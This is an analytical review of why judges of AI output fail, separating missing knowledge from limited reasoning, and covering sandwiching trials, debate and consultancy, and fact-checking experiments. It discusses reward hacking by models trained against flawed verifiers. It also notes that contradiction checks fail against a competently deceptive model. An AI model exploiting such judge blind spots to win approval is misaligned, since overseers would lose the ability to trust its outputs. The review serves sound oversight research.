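# Missing knowledge and limited reasoning as two causes of failure in judging AI outputs

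## Two ways a judge can fail

In research on AI oversight, a judge is the person or AI model that decides whether an AI system's output is correct. Some papers call it an "evaluator" or "verifier". Developers use judges to check finished systems and also during training, where the verdicts shape what the system becomes. A judge who is weaker than the system under review may lack a fact that the verdict depends on, or may have every fact and still fail to follow the inference from those facts to the verdict. It matters which failure has occurred because people prescribe different remedies for each.

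In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests. Much of what people want from AI can't be checked this way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to have a second model score the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studies a method between these two that is often used in medicine, law and finance. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight. A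 mistaken "yes" therefore directly changes the reward.

### What a wrong approval teaches

A false positive is a wrong output that the judge approves. When someone is checking a finished system, it lets one bad answer through. In training, it rewards the model for the mistake, which can lead to reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines reward hacking strictly, as a rise in the share of answers the verifier accepts between two points in training while the share of correct answers falls. The verifier accepted some wrong answers from the start in all three of the paper's settings, but correctness fell throughout in one, began to fall later in another, and kept rising along with acceptance in the third. Liu and colleagues saw the same divergence with judges that score an answer without first reasoning about it. The training judge's scores rose while those of a stronger reference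 judge started to drop.

A wrong approval can do harm, but the harm doesn't always extend to other questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models 814 times to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, with almost no effect on new questions. Errors that followed a pattern did carry over to new questions. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On questions it had never trained on, the resulting model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. Those were wrong rejections, so they are evidence about wrong approvals only by analogy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests wrong approvals directly by holding the false-positive rate fixed and varying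 how many questions share the same accepted wrong answer. The model exploited that answer more when more questions shared it. Two repairs to the verifier that removed equally many errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

Plesner and colleagues found, reassuringly, that a cheap judge picked with hindsight came within about one point, on average, of the best training judge available, at roughly a hundredth of the reference judges' grading cost. But very weak judges did harm, and one judge with respectable agreement scores also left its model worse than before training. The number of errors a judge makes is therefore a poor guide to the damage. It also matters a good deal whether the errors repeat, and this depends on their cause. A judge who doesn't know that two drugs interact will approve every answer that combines them, whereas a judge who loses track in long calculations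 should make more scattered errors, unless the mistakes all favor the same kind of answer.

### Telling the causes apart

A judge has a knowledge gap when the verdict depends on a fact, source or expertise that the judge lacks. A judge has a reasoning limit when the judge has all the needed facts but cannot carry out, or follow, the inference from them to the verdict. The two failures can't be told apart from the verdict alone. One way to distinguish them is to supply the missing fact without allowing more time, then separately supply more time or the intermediate steps without adding facts, and see which change corrects the verdict.

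Suppose a chatbot recommends 125 micrograms a day of digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its useful one, for an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kilograms. She also takes amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that raises the level of digoxin in the blood, so the standard advice is to cut the digoxin dose by 30 to 50 per cent. A judge who doesn't know this sees two common heart drugs at ordinary doses and approves. The judge would change the verdict if a pharmacist explained the interaction in one sentence, but not after another hour with her chart, which doesn't mention it.

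In a second case, the patient takes no amiodarone and the chatbot recommends 250 micrograms of digoxin a day. The judge has all the information needed to check this, including the dosing formulas and the patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, which is 1.2 milligrams per decilitre. Her kidney clearance is (140 − 80) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.2), times 0.85 for a woman, or about 35 millilitres a minute. The share of digoxin her body loses each day is 14 + 35 ÷ 5, or 21 per cent. A loading dose of 10 micrograms per kilogram comes to 600 micrograms, and 21 per cent of that is 126, so the chatbot's dose is about twice what it should be. If the judge loses track of the calculation, more time or writing down the intermediate results might help, but another fact about digoxin would not.

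A similar test exists for models that solve problems, but not for judges. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) interrupted the failed reasoning of eight fairly small models. They then added a prompt to think again, a short note of relevant information from a stronger model, or a note about an unrelated problem. They focused on what they call knowledge bottlenecks, points from which no sampled continuation had reached the right answer. At these points, the unrelated note did little, the prompt to think again helped modestly, and the relevant information helped far more. Where some continuations had already succeeded, thinking again was useful.

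I would not lean too hard on the labels.

Repeated failed samples can result from bad luck as easily as from a missing fact, and a helpful note from a stronger model may include a step of reasoning as well as information. Lee and colleagues also found that larger models made better use of the notes, so a judge can receive the missing fact and still fail to use it.

Medical calculation shows how easily missing knowledge can be mistaken for limited reasoning. The benchmark MedCalc-Bench gives a model a patient description and asks for one of 55 clinical scores, so low marks look like weak clinical reasoning. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put the formula in the prompt, and one mid-range model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding step-by-step guidance raised it by another half a point. By the counterfactual test, most of the failure was a knowledge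 gap, but the model could also run code, which may already have spared it some arithmetic. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) removes each aid in turn from a system that looks up formulas and runs code. Without the look-up, about 72% of first errors arose at the formula stage. Removing code also increased errors. Which cause shows up depends partly on the information and tools the model already has. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) accordingly places tasks on a continuum between the two.

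The two halves of the test can come out in several combinations:

| Fact supplied, time unchanged | Time or steps supplied, facts unchanged | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict corrected | Still wrong | Knowledge gap |
| Still wrong | Verdict corrected | Reasoning limit |
| Verdict corrected | Verdict corrected | Time-limited access, or a fact the judge could have derived |
| Still wrong | Still wrong, but both together correct it | Knowledge gap and reasoning limit at once |
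| Still wrong | Still wrong, even with both | Something else |

Time-limited access means that the judge can consult the source but has too little time to read it all. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) deliberately imposed this limit by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The judge has access to the passage that settles the question but may not reach it in time. Much ordinary review has the same limit. For example, a reviewer who would find the fault in an afternoon may have four minutes per answer. A judge could find even the digoxin interaction by searching, but would have to think to search for it.

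### The arithmetic of a long inference

Suppose a judge checks each step of an argument correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps. The chance of checking all *n* steps correctly is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 0.82 for 10 steps, below one half for 35, and about 0.36 for 50. To have a 0.95 chance of checking all 50 steps correctly, the judge would need to be right on each step about 99.9% of the time.

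A judge who lacks the deciding fact does not become more accurate with more time. Suppose half the prescriptions of a certain kind are dangerous, and nothing the judge can see distinguishes them from the safe ones. The judge will be right half the time, whether they spend a minute or a month. Evidence that is equally likely whether an answer is right or wrong leaves the probability that it is right at its prior, the value it had before the judge began. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) builds a formal theory of evaluation on a similar assumption, that a judge's output depends on the input only through what the judge perceives. A high prior can hide the problem. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are right, a judge who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

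Repeated checks can correct reasoning errors, but they don't supply missing knowledge. If the judge checks each of the 50 steps three times and takes the majority verdict, the chance of getting all 50 right rises from 0.36 to about 0.94, provided the errors are independent. A judge who has never heard of the digoxin interaction will approve the prescription on all three checks.

The 0.36 is the chance that the judge checks every step without error, not the chance of a correct verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes accepting a wrong step from rejecting a right one. If a judge makes each of these mistakes 2% of the time and rejects an answer on finding any bad step, a correct 50-step answer is approved only 36% of the time. An answer with one wrong step is approved only if the judge misses that step and raises no false alarm at the other 49, which happens less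 than 1% of the time. On these assumptions, length mostly causes false rejections. A judge who learns to ignore single doubts will accept more wrong answers. The original figure fits best where the judge must carry out the inference, as with the digoxin dose, and one mistake can make the result wrong.

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models' reasoning steps were wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. For a given average error rate, this clustering puts the errors in fewer chains and leaves more chains flawless, so 0.36 is, if anything, too pessimistic. In *APIFlow-Bench*, a test of AI agents on linked software tasks, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found that agents' pass rate on 20-part chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their pass rates on the separate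 parts. Some of that gap may come from the grading, which does not require a separate pass on every part.

Multiplying the steps' success rates also ignores recovery. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate the effect of recovery with a toy model. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a run with an error fails permanently with probability 0.05. If errors are never repaired, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. With a 0.25 chance of repair at each step, about six tenths do. A judge who notices an absurd dose and rechecks the working improves their chances in the same way. Real steps also vary in difficulty. If an argument has one difficult step and 49 trivial ones, its length is a poor guide to the judge's chances.

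### Errors with other causes

Some wrong verdicts come from inattention. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tendencies. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and neglect contrary evidence. Either can produce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer or explanation when it is wrong.

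Expertise only partly protects judges from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Each reader had the same training in both cases, so a knowledge gap alone cannot explain the drop.

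*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar result from a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could consult conventional references. Deliberate errors in half of the AI's recommendations still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points after adjustment. Deference may not explain the whole drop, because bad advice can also mislead a doctor who was already unsure of the facts.

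### The proposed remedies

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is one of several ways to study or strengthen a weak judge. It tests an oversight method by having non-experts use it to supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts. Experts check the result only at the end. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no clinical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. Bowman and colleagues' own first trial used exam questions and timed reading.

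In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AI in 2018, hoping that each side would expose the other's errors so the judge would not have to find them alone.

In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, and the judge questions the advocate before accepting or rejecting that answer. Experimenters usually assign the advocate the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the advocate argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

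Decomposition splits one long judgement into short ones that a limited judge can make. *NCV* (2025), for instance, breaks a chain of reasoning into pieces and has a model give a yes-or-no verdict on each.

The usual remedy for a knowledge gap is an expert, a search engine or cited evidence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate, because they lack the domain knowledge. But Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that even the best experts know only a narrow area. They propose asking each expert only to rule out answers that their own field shows to be wrong.

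The proposed remedy for a reasoning limit is decomposition or debate. If these remedies fit their causes, a source or a reference answer should help a judge who lacks a fact but do little for one who cannot follow the argument. Decomposition should help the second judge but do little for the first.

It is harder to tell which of the two failures debate addresses. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separate tasks in which the advocates can read an article that the judge cannot from tasks in which the judge has the same material but is less able. In the first kind, a hidden-information design, the advocates quote the article as they argue, so a better verdict may come more from the quoted facts than from the debate.

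## Non-experts supervising a chatbot on exam questions and timed reading

Sandwiching began as a way to practise on existing models for a problem expected in later ones. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, started with the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of writing about illness, and Cotra suspected it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default it didn't, because it tended to continue a prompt the way a random internet user might. Anyone who wanted the better advice had to find a way to get the model to give it, and would then struggle to tell whether the result was the best the model could do.

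In Cotra's version of sandwiching, experts first set a standard by training the model with their own demonstrations and feedback. Non-experts then try to match it using a process of their own. In her examples, people who can't code train a model to write short programs, people who know very little economics or physics train one to answer long questions in those fields, and people fluent in only English or only French train a translator.

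Cotra did not ask whether these people lack facts or the ability to reason from them, and her examples involve both. Someone with no French doesn't know what thousands of words mean. Cotra allows such a person a dictionary, which supplies many of those meanings, but the person still has to assemble the sentence. The aids she thinks likely also address both problems. Models that explain technical terms or fetch relevant papers would help with missing knowledge, splitting the problem among many people would help with limited reasoning, and simpler explanations could help with either. She also suggests training the workers and separating their good judgements from their mistakes, which would catch carelessness. If a project used all of these aids and succeeded, its success would not show which problem they had fixed.

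### The 2022 trial

Bowman and colleagues were the first to try the idea. They define non-experts as people missing "some crucial skills or knowledge", which combines the two causes. In the full procedure, the non-experts themselves decide when the model is good enough for the experts to check. Researchers repeat the cycle with better methods until non-experts can succeed on the first attempt and the experts should no longer be needed.

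The trial was much simpler. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. It answered questions from two existing benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, many from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts and supplied the stories for the five-minute reading task.

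Five people, hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI, worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the chatbot, then a different 100 without the chatbot, web search or any other source. This order slightly favours the unassisted round, which would get any benefit from practice. The results below cover four of the five people on each task.

| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY, five-minute limit (% correct) |
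|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best setting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Human with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. In its best setting, the chatbot wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model picked the most promising attempt, and the chatbot used that attempt to answer. Without these steps, it scored 57.2% on MMLU, the same as the human average, and 59.2% on QuALITY. The expert figures are less firm than they look in a table. The MMLU figure is the benchmark creators' guess at how a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from a team of readers with no time limit.

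People working with the chatbot therefore scored higher than they did alone, and about ten points higher than the chatbot did alone. The interface showed them the correct answer after every question. This taught them little about the material, since their accuracy with the chatbot rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But it let them find out which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. A real overseer, who must decide alone whether a method is reliable enough to use, would not get this feedback. Bowman and colleagues list this among the trial's main limitations.

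### Missing facts and missing time

On MMLU, the researchers expected the chatbot to know specialist facts that the participants lacked but to be poor at combining them, which the participants could do for it. On QuALITY, the participants needed no specialist knowledge and lacked only time. A quick keyword search would probably not have made up for the lack of time. The QuALITY paper reports that well-motivated readers given 45 seconds with the text could not answer reliably.

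Pooling the four participants' answers, with more weight given to confident ones, helped most on MMLU when they worked without the chatbot and most on QuALITY when they worked with it. Without the chatbot, pooling raised accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% on MMLU but only from 48.6% to 50.0% on QuALITY. With the chatbot, it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0% on MMLU and from 76.8% to 86.0% on QuALITY. One plausible explanation is that four people know different things, so on an MMLU question the one who knows the answer can outvote three who are guessing. That benefit shrinks once all four take their facts from the same chatbot and inherit its mistakes. On QuALITY, four hurried readers have little to pool until the chatbot helps each of them find passages, and they won't all find the same ones. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a guess because there were only four people per task.

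The participants also kept notes, which show that on MMLU they came to trust the chatbot's statements of fact and distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic. Several learned to ask for definitions and particular facts first and for the answer last. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". One of the published conversations is about a deed that forbids the buyers of some farmland to divide it into lots smaller than two acres. The participant asked separately what lawyers mean by a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment and an easement. The chatbot supplied the legal knowledge the participant lacked, and with those definitions it is easy to identify the restriction as a negative covenant.

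A person with a knowledge gap is badly placed to know when to stop trusting a chatbot's factual claims. In another published conversation, the question was which style of leadership got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. According to the answer key, it was the authoritarian style. The participant put two of the options to the chatbot as true-or-false statements, starting a new conversation for each query so that it could not simply stay consistent with its earlier replies. This kind of check exposes a false claim only if the model doesn't repeat it, and here both replies denied that authoritarian groups did best, though they disagreed about whether those groups did moderately well or worst of all. The participant chose "democratic".

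On QuALITY, participants could check the chatbot's answers much better. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story to see whether the quotation was real. Even a paraphrase usually contained a distinctive term they could search for. The method worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, because the chatbot was more likely to make things up.

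With the chatbot, participants' average confidence on QuALITY rose from 38% to 75%, close to their actual accuracy of 76.8%. On MMLU it rose from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75.4%. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled on MMLU, from 6 to 12 points, but fell on QuALITY, from 17 to 7. Of the answers where the pooled vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, 19% were wrong on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. The chatbot made people more accurate on both tasks, but on MMLU, where they could not look anything up, it also left them less able to tell which of their answers were wrong.

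### The two people left out

The fifth participant on each task did far better alone than the other four. The one on MMLU scored 84%, while the rest averaged 57%, and the one on QuALITY scored 89%, while the rest averaged 49%. Both participants also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues left them out of the analysis because sandwiching requires people less capable than the model. They could not completely rule out cheating, but concluded from their other dealings with the two that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

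The different talents that help people on MMLU and QuALITY confirm that the tasks test different things. A person who knows many facts does well on MMLU, and a person who can read 5,000 words in five minutes does well on QuALITY. Neither needs to be unusually good at following a long argument.

Dropping the best performers after seeing their scores is still awkward, and with five people per task it removes a fifth of the data. With them included, the unassisted averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The exclusion probably didn't create the main result. Even if the chatbot had made no difference to these two people, the average gain across all five would have been about 15 points on MMLU and 23 on QuALITY. But the exclusion hides whether a capable judge gets worse with an unreliable assistant. Someone who scores 84% alone could do much worse by relying on a source that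 is right about 60% of the time, and the authors concede that removing such people makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

The participants credited their questioning for their success, and Bowman and colleagues largely agreed. But Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Participants who reset the conversation, which was meant to help them catch the chatbot's mistakes, were also less likely to be right. The same patterns appeared in the original team's replication with a stronger model, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages. In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy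 was highest when participants sent no messages.

They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. A team could perform better this way than either member alone without anyone judging the chatbot's output, as long as the person and the chatbot knew different things.

A rough calculation shows how much the rule could raise scores. If participants either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, they would have to know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. If they accepted the chatbot's reply on the other 57% of questions, and it was right 57.2% of the time there too, the team would score 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the questions that people can't answer are probably harder than average for the chatbot as well, and real people's hunches are better than random guesses.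 Still, participants could reach the headline result on MMLU without any skill at oversight.

The correlation between longer conversations and lower accuracy is weak evidence about whether questioning the chatbot helped. People ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so the correlation would appear even if every message helped. Testing the effect of questioning would require varying the amount of it at random. The transcripts do show that people still got the hardest questions wrong after the longest conversations, and that much of the accuracy came from answers that needed no questioning.

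On QuALITY, by contrast, participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues explain that the rule was of no use there because nobody could already know the plot of a story they had no time to read. The timer may also have kept all the conversations to a similar length. The same rough calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. Even 72% is generous, because the calculation assumes that participants could spend five minutes finding out whether they knew the answer and still have time to ask the chatbot. The reanalysis therefore weakens the timed reading result less than the exam result. Participants in the timed reading task seem to have used the chatbot to find passages that they then judged for themselves.

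### A test with less to know

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment (Study 1) in which people could rarely answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine, and one on which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, an artificial language that hardly anyone speaks. They chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, answered exactly 75% of them correctly when asked directly. Each participant got three questions that the model had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

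Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without using outside sources, and gave their probabilities again. The instructions included techniques that had seemed to work in 2022, such as asking for particular facts first and resetting the conversation to check for contradictions. Half the participants also read two model-written arguments before they began, one for each answer. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

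Alone, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. The rule from the exam questions could not have helped much here. By the same arithmetic as before, participants who score 55% on two-option questions know about a tenth of the answers, and using that knowledge perfectly would have raised the team's score only to about 78%.

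Participants were much more accurate when the model was right than when it was wrong. Each of the 192 participants saw one wrong answer, and 72 of them (37.5%) overruled it. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Talking with the model multiplied the odds participants gave its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right, and roughly doubled them when it was wrong. So people did notice some signs that an answer was wrong, but usually not enough to overrule it.

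The researchers read the 72 successful conversations to see how participants had reached the right answer. In 20 of them, the model had simply changed its answer and argued for the correct one. Another 12 came from slips, breaches of the rules, prior knowledge or luck. In the remaining 40, the participant caught the model in a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Participants therefore overcame about a fifth of the model's errors through the kind of questioning that oversight is supposed to consist of. Even these successes depended on the model's inconsistency, and Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently mistaken or competently deceptive.

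Participants who read an argument for each side scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to count as an improvement in the planned analysis. However, they were clearly more accurate than the others when the model's answer was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right. This comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it beforehand. The arguments also made people defer less to the model. Their odds on its answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group.

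The data don't establish that the opposing argument supplied a missing fact or exposed a faulty inference. If it had done either, it should have weakened people's trust in wrong answers more than in right ones, but there was no significant difference between the two. The participants may only have become more sceptical in general, which is useful when people over-rely on a model but doesn't require them to understand the question any better. Their probabilities were slightly less accurate overall than those of the other group, who had deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

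Half the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, and they did no better than the rest, which counts a little against laziness as the explanation for people's mistakes. The bonus required GPT-3.5 to improve by ten percentage points when it imitated the participant's questioning, and the best participant missed it by a tenth of a point. Participants also took short tests of numeracy and logic. Those who were better at numeracy or syllogisms were slightly more accurate, but neither skill predicted much once the researchers took other factors into account. This is only weak evidence that reasoning ability was not the main limit, because a score based on four questions is so noisy that even a strong relation would look weak.

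Missing knowledge is the more obvious explanation. Nobody can tell whether a Lojban sentence is grammatical without knowing any Lojban, and the participants had no source except the model under test. But answering the legal questions requires applying a rule to a set of events as well as knowing the rule, and a participant who got one wrong could have failed at either. Recchia and colleagues stress that their negative results apply to the simple methods they tried and are little evidence about more elaborate ones. Access to other sources does not necessarily solve the problem, since in their second study people who searched the web became more confident in the model's wrong answers too.

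### What sandwiching leaves untested

The chatbot helped most clearly when people had limited time to read. People who could not read a whole story used a fallible chatbot to find the relevant part, checked its quotations and gained 28 points. When people lacked specialist facts, the chatbot supplied many of them, but the team's lead over the chatbot on MMLU may come as much from what participants already knew as from their judgement of what the chatbot told them. That lead would shrink as models gained all the knowledge their judges have. In Study 1, where the judges knew almost nothing relevant, people still did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone.

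The experiments provide almost no evidence about failures caused by limited reasoning alone. Neither of the 2022 tasks gave participants all the facts and enough time but an argument too long to follow. The closest evidence is that participants distrusted the chatbot's long chains of reasoning. But they were responding to the chatbot's weakness in 2022, when it made arithmetic mistakes that an attentive adult could spot. Their situation differs from that of a judge who reasons less well than the chatbot.

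Later work on sandwiching has not separated the two causes either. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used sandwiching to study people who ask an AI to build a website but don't know how to specify one. They describe these users as held back by "limited cognitive bandwidth or insufficient software development expertise". Their method breaks the specification into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose among or rank a few options for each. This addresses both causes at once, because short questions are less taxing and the options show users what there is to decide, which someone without expertise doesn't know.

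The results don't separate these effects, and they are less impressive than the headline improvement of 54% suggests. That figure compares the method with free-form conversation on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the share of requirements met rose from 0.359 to 0.554. Free-form conversation was a poor benchmark, because the same model met 0.464 of the requirements without asking the user anything. Against that, the gain is 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is about 4%, and with GPT-5, where conversation was slightly better than asking nothing, it is 33%. The users in these comparisons were simulated by another language model that had the full list of requirements, so the results are also weak evidence about what real non-experts lack. The method does let users reply that a question is beyond their understanding. Counting those replies from real people could help to separate the causes, because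 it would give a rough measure of how often knowledge was the obstacle.

A chess position comes closer to isolating reasoning, since every piece is in view. *Deception Chess* describes an informal game in which a player had one honest adviser and two deceptive ones to help against a chess engine. A single game can't show how often a judge would choose the right advice. A more direct test would keep the exam questions and vary the help. Some participants would get a textbook page with the relevant facts but no worked answer, and others would get the worked steps but no new facts. The researchers would then compare how many of the chatbot's errors each group caught.

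## Human fact-checkers given search results or AI explanations

Several fact-checking experiments come close to that test. They give some people passages from sources and others an AI's explanation of what the sources show. Readers of the passages get facts and must work out what follows from them, while the explanation also draws those conclusions for the reader, though they may be wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these experiments, conducted at Google DeepMind. Judges decided whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers also rated every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with these fact-checkers,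 who will have made some mistakes.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

One judge was an AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, picks out relevant quotations, explains what they show and rates the claim. It rates the sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate. The rater repeats this process 50 times per sentence. A program discards the runs with formatting errors, which leaves about 33, and the most common verdict among them becomes the final one. The rater's confidence is the share of runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs find a sentence accurate, for example, the confidence is 0.61.

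The other judges were online workers whom the researchers had not selected for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web for themselves.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1 |
| Majority of several people | 80.6 |
| AI rater | 87.7 |
| AI rater, with doubtful sentences sent to people | 89.3 |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3 |

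The routing in the last two rows keeps the AI's verdict if its confidence is above 0.62 and otherwise replaces it with the majority verdict of several people. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The roughly 30 extra correct verdicts account for the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%, so sending those to people as well would have lowered accuracy.

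The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. A more serious limit is that routing corrects only the errors the AI is unsure about. Judging from the figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences it kept, which no human checked.

### Nine kinds of help

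Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They divided people into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw various combinations of the AI's search results, the quotations it had selected from them, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, which amounts to a one-round debate.

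The scores below are for single people on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| Help shown | All (%) | AI's verdict right (%) | AI's verdict wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 (implied by the other figures) |
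| Two opposing outputs | 64.9 | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with selected quotations were the only help that clearly raised accuracy overall. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did far worse than they did alone. This over-reliance also appeared when people saw the verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning. Accuracy on the AI's mistakes also dropped when people saw only the verdict, or the reasoning without the verdict. Those drops could be due to chance, but I would not conclude from this that a bare verdict is harmless.

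The debate did not clearly help or hurt. People may have ignored it because it had twice as much text as any other kind of help, and because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

Everyone in the experiment could search the web, and the people who saw only the search results had the same quotations somewhere in front of them. That group took longer per sentence than any other and did no better than people working alone. Having someone pick out the relevant lines helped, so the quotations seem to have made up for a lack of time to find the information more than for missing knowledge in the strict sense.

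The quotations could also help when the AI's verdict was wrong. An AI can find the right page but misread it, and a person who sees the page may read it correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of over-reliance misses this, since it sorts sentences by the AI's final verdict and not by the quality of each step.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. In a repeat of the experiment, people could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

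### The effect of practice

The 91.3% in the first table comes from a later round, open to everyone who had taken part before, in which people saw the search results and quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, against 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. But many of them had done the task before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

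In a third wave of experiments, individuals working unaided scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. These scores were slightly higher than the earlier group's with quotations. Quotations made no clear difference for these practised judges. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%.

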